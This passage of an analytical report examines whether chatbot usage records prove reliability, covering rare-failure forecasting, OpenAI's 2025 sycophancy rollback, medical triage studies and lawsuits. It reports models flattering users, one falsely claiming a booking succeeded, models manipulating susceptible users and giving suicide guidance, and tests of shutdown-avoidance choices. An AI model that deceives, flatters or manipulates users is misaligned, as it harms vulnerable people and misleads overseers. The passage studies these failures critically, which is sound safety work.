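- at least a year of service, in more than one application
- enough operating time for the level of safety required
- a known pattern of demands on the software
- procedures for detecting and recording failures, and no safety-related failures.

The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) describes the standard's requirements as very demanding and leaves overall responsibility with the end user. If a hospital followed the same principle, it could not simply accept a chatbot maker's word that millions of consumers had already tested the product.

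Popular consumer AI easily gets enough use to meet IEC's requirements. IEC calls for 300 failure-free uses to show a failure rate below 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, and 690,000 to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 99.9% confidence. A large chatbot could pass the higher figure within hours. But a use counts only if it involves the function being assessed. IEC gives the example of a routine that checks for hardware faults. If no fault occurs during the period, there is no evidence that the routine can detect one. Similarly, for a chatbot that tells users when to seek urgent medical help, only conversations in which someone needed that help count towards its track record.

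Keeping the same version is much harder for a developer that practises iterative deployment. Pan and colleagues say that a claim about an AI system's reliability must rest on results for the exact configuration in use. If the developer changes the model, its instructions or the tools it can call, engineers should retest whatever the change might affect. When developers fix a fault they have found, they therefore create a new version, and strictly speaking its track record starts at zero.

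The strict view can go too far, because correcting the address of one shop in a chatbot's database probably doesn't affect the rest of its behaviour, and a large developer can collect millions of uses of a new version within days. But small changes in training can have broad effects, as when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. A developer that wants credit for the old version's record needs to show that the change was narrow, not just claim that the new version is better.

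Safety engineers also differ over how closely the old and new uses must match. According to Omron, a maker of industrial control equipment, the standard's hardware rules accept previous conditions of use that are the same or sufficiently close. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the statistics are valid only if the inputs follow an identical distribution. They describe software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. A customer might match the old pattern of use except for occasionally sending that combination, and the software would then fail despite its excellent record.

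Read literally, their condition would rule out almost any statistical claim about a chatbot, since people hardly ever have the same long conversation twice. How closely the new inputs must match the old ones depends on the target failure rate. If the old record doesn't cover one in a thousand of the new domain's inputs, the system might fail on all of those, so no record from the old domain, however long, can guarantee a failure rate below one in a thousand. That limit could be acceptable for a chatbot that recommends restaurants, but not for a system that must fail less than once in a million uses.

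Engineers may also overlook a condition that matters. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS and assured assessors that their software had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. The developers could have recorded years of successful operation without discovering the dependence, as long as nobody interfered with the signal.

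Consumer AI is probably weakest on failure reporting. Ladkin and Littlewood say that the mathematics requires every failure to be detected and recorded. If users report only one failure in a hundred, the true failure rate is 100 times the reported rate. After a million uses with no reports, the rule of three puts the reported rate below 3 in a million, so the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000.

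Users and journalists publicly describe many failures of AI systems, but Pan and colleagues note that these accounts rarely include how much people used the system. Ten bad answers in a thousand conversations would call for a very different decision than ten in a billion. Pan and colleagues therefore use the accounts to study the causes of failures, not to calculate failure rates.

Consumer records may also list dangerous errors as harmless. IEC cautions that a failure may be critical to safety in one context and not in another. Suppose a chatbot confuses milligrams with micrograms while helping a student with homework. The student loses a mark, and the developer may not count the error as a safety failure. A nurse who relied on the same answer could give a patient a thousand times the intended dose. Before using a consumer record in medicine, someone would have to review the logged errors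 again for the harm each could have done to a patient.

Even when a component meets every condition, IEC expects a good history to be sufficient by itself only rarely. Its more detailed specification for reusing existing software, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), covers proven-in-use claims only for the lower two of the standard's four safety levels. At the highest level, a system in continuous operation must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. IEC was unwilling to rely on a track record at that level even for industrial software, which does narrow jobs and changes slowly. A chatbot that does thousands of different jobs and changes every few weeks has a weaker claim.

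### What scale can reveal

A large record is more useful for discovering failures. Edward Adams, in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), reported that many software faults surface only after thousands of years of use. No laboratory could run a test that long, but a large customer base accumulates that much use quickly. A fault that appears once in 2,000 years of use will appear about 50 times a year among 100,000 customers.

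Fixing one such fault may do little for reliability if the program has many others like it. With 1,000 of them, the program would fail about once every two years for each customer, whether or not one was fixed. Some faults may also be rare only because current customers seldom create the conditions that trigger them. Such a fault would appear every day in a hospital where those conditions arose daily. Rare faults can also escape a staged rollout, because a small group of users may never encounter a fault that the full population would find within a day.

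In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) have since presented a way to estimate how likely rare failures of language models are before anyone sees one. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request for instructions to make a poison might lead to 999 refusals and one useful answer. The researchers call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They can measure it by asking the same question many times, or sometimes by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular answer.

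The rule of three gives the same result for every run of 1,000 harmless answers. A tester can use elicitation probabilities to tell whether the model came close to a harmful answer during the run. The tester can then use extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to estimate how close the model would come in a much larger run.

Their method has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of each query in a test set, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
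2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of how rare a score that high is. For many kinds of data, the points at this extreme lie close to a straight line.
3. Extend the line to predict the highest score, and so the highest probability, among a much larger number of queries.

Suppose the riskiest query in a typical set of 100 has a 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in a set of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has halved, and if the scores follow a straight line, it halves again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen only harmless answers.

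Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a model to write 100,000 queries about each substance. They then made forecasts from samples of up to 1,000 queries and compared those forecasts with results for up to 90,000. Across all settings, the forecast probability for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, that share rose to 86%.

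Some forecasts were far off. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. These were mostly errors about very small probabilities, and the average difference between the predicted and true values was less than two percentage points. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, underestimating the danger is the more dangerous mistake. The method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve for the scores.

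The researchers also predicted the chance that at least one answer in a large deployment would be harmful. They found that this chance could be high even when no single query was very risky, because small risks add up over enough queries. Their forecasts from 1,000 queries to deployments of up to 500,000 were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. Forecasts this rough can't show that a system meets a precise safety target, but they can give a developer reason to distrust a clean test.

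These results assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the distribution, though they note that attackers adapt and that people put models to new uses. They also did not check forecasts for deployments more than about 1,000 times larger than the test, because generating the millions or billions of queries needed would have cost too much. They expect the method to extend to such scales, which is plausible if the straight line continues, but the ten queries that determine the line may not include the kind of input that causes the worst failures.

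The method could therefore make a small test in a hospital much more useful, but it doesn't turn a consumer record into evidence about hospitals. A developer could collect 1,000 real medical cases, have the model answer each one many times without showing the answers to anyone treating the patients, and forecast the worst result among 100,000 similar cases. The hospital would learn more about its own risk from that forecast than from a billion consumer conversations about homework.

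Applying the approach to diagnosis would also be harder than the original experiment. The researchers could recognise dangerous information about chlorine gas by looking for the word "bleach", but a developer would need to know the right diagnosis for every case in the sample to recognise the wrong ones. The approach is also poorly suited to a model that is always wrong about one rare disease and always right about everything else. If the sample doesn't include that disease, it may contain no sign of the failure.

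Another of the team's experiments comes closer to testing what happens when a model's use changes. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions that assigned a model different roles in fields such as sales, business and medicine. Under these instructions, they asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They forecast how likely the model was to choose the bad option under the most dangerous instructions. Where no instructions in the test had made the bad option the more likely choice, the forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average. A developer could use this approach to look for risky roles before customers create them. But the questions were artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that a model's answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

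## What did chatbots teach their makers, and what did user feedback hide?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this fault *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them whether or not they deserve it. The episode is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a long account of its mistake and reporters later interviewed employees.

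### The update of April 2025

The update changed GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such changes. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them.

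The April adjustments included fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In review, the new version did well on the company's standard test sets. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide. No test before launch measured sycophancy. Next came A/B tests, in which a small share of users get a new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that one candidate, known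 internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had opened a discussion channel about sycophancy itself. On either account, the decision-makers gave more weight to favorable user data than to a warning from experts.

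The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The speed with which OpenAI caught the problem is good evidence for iterative deployment. Within two days of completing the rollout, the company recognised a fault that its tests had missed. It then added tests for sycophancy, promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when the A/B results looked good, and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared the company's account to a good post-mortem of a service outage. He thought the biggest mistake was trusting the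 metrics over the testers.

The episode also counts against relying on users. Training had rewarded the model for answers that people liked, and the A/B test then measured whether people liked the answers. The test was therefore unlikely to catch a model that had learned to please. Millidge's proposal to reserve some tests that developers never train against is meant to prevent this overlap, which was easy to miss here because the training signal and the test looked like separate parts of the process. Complaints from vocal users exposed the fault. They discussed the chatbot in public, where they could see that it was praising everyone.

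The rollback was also less complete than it looked. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG, whose gains in mathematics, science and coding it didn't want to lose. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI corrected the conspicuous sycophancy in days, but a milder form stayed in use for more than four months, until a less sycophantic default model, GPT-5, arrived in August.

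### A reward that nobody wrote down

OpenAI rewarded responses that users approved of, and users approved of flattery, so the company rewarded flattery without intending to. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) shows that something similar can happen without a thumbs-up button, whenever a developer trains a new model on the old model's outputs that people chose to keep.

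Their proof compares two kinds of training. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, called REINFORCE, each training step follows the average of

R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, ∇ log π(y | x) is the change to the model's parameters that raises that probability fastest, and R is the reward. Suppose R is 1 for every answer a user keeps and 0 for every answer a user discards. The discarded answers then contribute nothing to the average, which points in the same direction as ordinary training to imitate the kept answers. A developer who thinks it is only collecting good examples is therefore also doing reinforcement learning, with the users' choices as the reward.

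This process can quickly amplify small preferences. Suppose a model starts by giving flattering and frank answers equally often, and in each round users keep 60% of the flattering ones and 50% of the frank ones. If each new model reproduces the mix of answers that users kept from the last, the ratio of flattering to frank answers rises by a fifth every round. After ten rounds, 86% of answers are flattering.

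The same mechanism can improve models a lot when the selection is sound. Corrêa and colleagues had a small model attempt 1,000 puzzles in each of three areas, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. A program checked the answers, and the researchers trained the next model on the correct ones. After five generations, the models solved about three times as many block puzzles as the original, and five times as many in an area based on planning Mars rovers' work. The phrasing of an answer doesn't affect a program that checks whether the blocks are in the right place, but it does affect people's choices. The researchers warn that the hidden reward from those choices may work against a model's safety training.

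In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to mark the model down for mentioning it, so the model learned to say it had made the booking. In another, users described a harmful temptation to the model, which was acting as a therapist, and it learned to encourage those who would reward it for doing so.

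When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety training improved the scores but changed the behaviour little. Susceptible users were fairly easy to recognise, because the background the researchers wrote for them implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Still, the experiment shows how a developer could see average satisfaction rise while a small group of users came to harm.

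Real people also reward answers that mislead them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants it tested, and traced part of it to the human preference data used in training. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on users in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They also gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an internet forum whose members had judged each writer to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases, on average, the models told the writer they were not in the wrong.

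They then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again, which shows that people may prefer answers that make their judgement worse. The participants reported what they intended to do after one conversation, so the study didn't measure whether their relationships suffered.

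Evidence from actual use supports this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by agreeing that strangers were persecuting the user. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand posed a severe risk of distorting a user's picture of reality. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm because they couldn't follow users after the chat ended. The users who rate conversations may also not be typical.

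### What mass use revealed

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards for people in crisis, which it had built mainly around short exchanges, could become less reliable as a conversation went on. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die, then give a harmful answer many messages later, because parts of its safety training degraded over long exchanges. A test made up of single questions would not find this fault, however many questions it included.

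The same document describes a less obvious failure. A user might cheerfully tell ChatGPT that, after two nights without sleep, they have realised they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might take this for play and encourage it by asking curious questions. The danger is the user's condition, which their words express only indirectly.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI had been slow to see the pattern partly because its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. Some of the earliest warnings were emails that Altman and other executives received in March 2025 from people who said the chatbot understood them as no person ever had.

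*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, reported the company's first estimates of the scale and the measured effects of an update to GPT-5. The table also shows what each percentage would mean for a service with a billion weekly users.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
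| People per billion weekly users | 700,000 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Fall in poor responses in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in poor responses to hard cases, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Good responses to hard cases, as scored automatically | 27% before, 92% after | 77% before, 91% after | 50% before, 97% after |

The top rows count people who seemed to be in difficulty, most of whom would probably have been in difficulty without ChatGPT. The groups also overlap. OpenAI cautions that conditions this rare are hard to count. For example, a detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand would flag about 0.1% of users by mistake, more than the 0.07% reported for psychosis and mania.

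The improvements look large, but they were smaller in the clinicians' ratings than in the automatic scores. One might have expected the opposite, because the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while the automatic scores compared it with an earlier GPT-5 that OpenAI had already described as better than GPT-4o. One possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance. The clinicians also disagreed with one another in roughly a quarter of cases. None of these figures measures whether fewer people came to harm.

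OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations, on a new set of difficult examples. Yet in May 2026 *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that further changes had raised safe responses by 50% in long test conversations involving suicide or self-harm. The company had also begun to carry short notes about serious warning signs from one conversation to the next, so that users wouldn't lose the protection by opening a new chat. With the notes, safe responses in such cases rose by 39%. OpenAI had publicly identified both problems nine months earlier.

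Other changes brought people back into the process. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* describes a feature that lets users name a trusted contact. If the system detects a risk of suicide, trained staff review the situation before anyone alerts the contact. This gives users a human fallback that ordinary chatbot conversations lack, but only if they have named a contact and the system detects the risk.

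Users objected to some of the repairs. Many found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. By October 2025 Altman was promising them a warmer chatbot, and the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a revolt among the model's remaining users, who by the company's count made up 0.1% of the total. A developer that followed its satisfaction ratings in these months would have concluded that it was making the product worse.

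### How a rare harm becomes many

If a chatbot with a billion weekly users seriously harms one in a million of them each week, it harms 1,000 people a week, or 52,000 a year. At one in 100 million, it still harms 520 a year.

At the higher rate, a week-long A/B test on 100,000 people would have only about a 10% chance of including even one case. A developer would have trouble noticing the harm even after a full launch. If all 1,000 weekly cases occurred among the 1.5 million people showing signs of suicidal intent, they would make up fewer than one in a thousand of that group, and the totals would not distinguish them from people the chatbot had not affected.

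Even after a fix, a small failure rate can affect many people. If the chatbot responds badly to 1% of those 1.5 million people, that is 15,000 people a week, and a 65% improvement still leaves 5,250. OpenAI could report real progress every few months and still produce enough failures to lead to lawsuits.

### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family, and in its final messages it gave him practical instructions. He died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August.

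Seven more suits followed in California in November, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and harmful delusions, even people with no history of mental illness (Fortune, 2025). The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), which helped bring the cases, alleged that OpenAI had rushed out GPT-4o without proper testing. If ChatGPT did harm people with no known vulnerability, OpenAI can't solve the problem just by identifying fragile users. Altman has said serious problems affect a very small percentage of users in fragile mental states. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this may understate the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

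State governments then took up the issue with OpenAI and other chatbot companies. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that Kentucky sued the maker of Character.AI in January, a month after 42 attorneys general urged more than a dozen companies to guard against sycophantic and delusional outputs. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI.

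On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. They mainly charge that the company made unfounded safety claims about a harmful product, particularly to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states say that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged.

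The published record supports a narrower claim on that last point. The account of the April update suggests that OpenAI trained the model on user approval without foreseeing the result, and quickly withdrew the worst version. But the company tracked how often people came back, and it released the update, called HH, after those figures had improved and its own staff had objected. A court may care more about what the company knew than about whether it intended the model to flatter users.

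OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It said no system could be perfect and called for policies that cover the whole industry. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, adds that, by the company's figures, nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, building skills or getting things done, and that teenage users average under 15 minutes a day on it. Those figures describe typical teenagers rather than the unusual ones the suits concern. An average of 15 minutes is compatible with a small number of teenagers talking to the chatbot for hours.

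### Was the setting ever forgiving?

Consumer chat was forgiving when a chatbot endorsed the idea of a soggy cereal cafe. The error was harmless and obvious to everyone, and nobody acted on it. But when a chatbot agrees with someone who is losing touch with reality, the harm may be grave and permanent. It happens in private, and the person may feel understood at last. The only human in the conversation who could catch the error is the user, whose judgement it is damaging.

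ChatGPT's users, not OpenAI, moved it from an easy setting to a dangerous one by bringing it different problems. After the April episode, OpenAI wrote that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier.

In 2020 the makers of Replika, an app that offered artificial companions, were using OpenAI's technology, and some of their customers came to depend on it to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the underlying model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance about suicide and eating disorders. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A few researchers had found the basic hazard by testing for it years before mass use revealed how many people were at risk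 and how safeguards weakened in long conversations.

OpenAI could have treated ChatGPT from the start as a product with a small but high-stakes use. It could have searched for signs of distress and tested long conversations before hundreds of millions of people were having them. It would still have needed real conversations to learn what people in crisis say, but it could have collected that evidence with more protection in place.

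### What a hospital could use

Several of these findings apply directly to medicine. A sycophantic model may agree with a doctor's mistaken diagnosis as readily as with a bad business plan. Engineers can test for this by presenting the same case twice, once with the doctor's wrong suggestion and once without, and checking whether the model's answer changes. They can test conversations as long as the ones clinicians will have. They can also test all the changes to a model together instead of assuming that changes that worked separately will work in combination.

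The fixes carry over to other domains less well than the discoveries do. Directing someone to a crisis line is useless when the problem is a wrong drug dose. OpenAI designed its notes about past warning signs for cases involving suicide and violence, and it has said only that it may explore similar methods in other high-risk areas.

Approval ratings are the least safe thing to carry over to high-stakes domains. They work tolerably well when users can check the answer, as a programmer can by running the code. OpenAI observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, whereas a thumbs-up may mean only that the user enjoyed the answer. A patient who receives unwarranted reassurance about a lump may well approve of the answer because they can't check it.

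Collecting more ratings doesn't help with this problem. Suppose 55% of patients prefer a reassuring wrong answer to a worrying right one. The developer couldn't be sure of that preference from 100 ratings, but with a million it would be almost certain, and would train the model to give the wrong answer. To learn which answer was correct, the developer would need later diagnoses, or specialists who judged a sample of cases without first seeing what the model had told the patient.

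## What happens when the same models are given consequential work?

GPT-4o, the model that flattered ChatGPT's users in April 2025, has also given medical advice in several large studies. In Britain, members of the public who consulted it did no better than people who mostly used search engines. In Kenya, clinicians who worked with it wrote better diagnoses and treatment plans. The versions differed somewhat, but it mattered more who used the model and how its advice reached them.

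### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led randomised study of 1,298 British adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that someone might face at home, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a response and name the relevant conditions. Some consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

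When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

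The transcripts show two points at which the models' knowledge failed to reach participants. First, a model mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because the user had left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, the models made an average of 2.2 suggestions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants picked out the correct ones little better than chance. The models could also be inconsistent. When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was advised to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

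In everyday chat, the user can catch the model's mistakes, for example by noticing a bad restaurant tip and ignoring it. Most of these participants couldn't do the same for a diagnosis. A doctor would have asked about the symptoms they left out, but a patient doesn't know which symptoms matter.

Ordinary tests before release would not have revealed the problem. In several cases a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a topic, while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how well people did.

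The participants were not ill, and the researchers collected their data in 2024 with models that developers have since replaced. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but a lack of it was not the main problem. They might be better at getting users to mention symptoms they left out, but a developer could establish this only by testing the models with people.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

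OpenAI now collects better feedback on medical answers than thumbs-up ratings. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and researchers turn their comments into criteria for judging models. Physicians can recognise false reassurance that a patient would welcome, but they can't see whether the patient understood the answer.

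In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that, as Medical Economics reports, invites patients to connect their medical records. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. The system had to choose one of four levels of urgency. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once.

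That percentage comes from 64 responses to four cases, which covered just two conditions, each with and without test results: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The system made no such error in 128 responses to textbook emergencies, such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. In the asthma case, it identified the patient's rising carbon dioxide but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The researchers found a specific failure mode, in which the system judges patients by their current condition and neglects signs that they are getting worse, but they did not measure how often it misses emergencies in general.

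Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, questioned the figure. The original test made the system answer with a letter from A to D and barred it from asking questions. The researchers ran one version of each of the 60 cases through six other models. On the four emergency cases, the models chose too low a level of urgency 17% of the time in the original format and 50% of the time when they could answer freely. All the free answers scored as too low recommended same-day care, when the right answer was to go to the emergency department immediately. Of all the free answers, 60% told the patient to seek more urgent care depending on something the patient was to check or report.

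In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, the letter format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free answers but chose the matching letter only 4 times in 25. So the format can make a model look either more or less dangerous than its prose. The team didn't test ChatGPT Health, and advice to be seen the same day may be too slow for someone who can't breathe. Conditional advice also relies on the patient to check the right thing, and Bean's participants were poor at acting on a model's advice.

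Other tests have found smaller but still serious error rates. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than needed in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 missed emergencies. The chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 of those answers, but they did so in about 96% of all their answers, so a user would have learned almost nothing from their stated confidence.

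The most troubling evidence that fixes may not carry over to medicine comes from tests of how ChatGPT Health responds to suicidal patients. OpenAI had by then spent months improving how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis. When Ramaswamy and colleagues described a suicidal patient who had a method in mind, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis banner in all 16 versions of the case. When they added normal blood test results, it displayed the banner in none. The banner appeared in only four of 14 other written cases of suicidal thoughts. Blood results can't show whether someone is in danger of suicide. They are probably uncommon in ordinary conversations about despair, but a service that connects to medical records will receive them constantly.

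### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

The most encouraging medical evidence comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of academic training and a year's internship provide most of the care. As the officer types notes, Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends them to GPT-4o with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines, then shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer may ignore a yellow warning but must read a red one before continuing, and always makes the final decision.

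*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without an AI tool. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had the tool. It prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14. Staff from Penda and OpenAI carried out the study together, and both organizations had an interest in the result.

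Penda had used iterative deployment in medicine. In the first version, officers had to click a button for advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. A review of 100 cases found no harmful advice but many good suggestions that officers had not acted on. The second version checked every visit automatically. In testing, staff found that it gave too many red warnings about incomplete patient histories. They raised the threshold so that officers would not get used to dismissing warnings. Penda could learn from these faults with little risk to patients because a trained person decided whether to act on each piece of advice.

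*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of whether patients recovered better. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Officers with the tool again wrote better notes, including more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

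Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool. If they would have recognised every case of serious harm, finding none among 4,693 patients puts the rate below about one in 1,560, by the rule of three. Penda handles more than 1,000 visits a day, so a rate just below that limit would mean over 200 serious harms a year. The researchers acknowledge that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

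The trial also shows how hard it is to make a human fallback work well. Experts examined 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, and about 4% at least somewhat unsafe. Officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the experts considered their decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 716. Since most of the advice was sound, officers probably erred mainly by disregarding good warnings. Always following the advice would avoid those errors, but officers would then provide no protection against the unsafe 4%.

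GPT-4o's advice was useful to clinical officers because they could describe a case in medical terms and judge the reply, and because Penda had spent a year adapting the tool to its clinics. Very little of that usefulness came from ChatGPT's consumer record. Makers of regulated diagnostic devices face the same problem, since better readings do not necessarily make patients healthier.

### Invented citations in court

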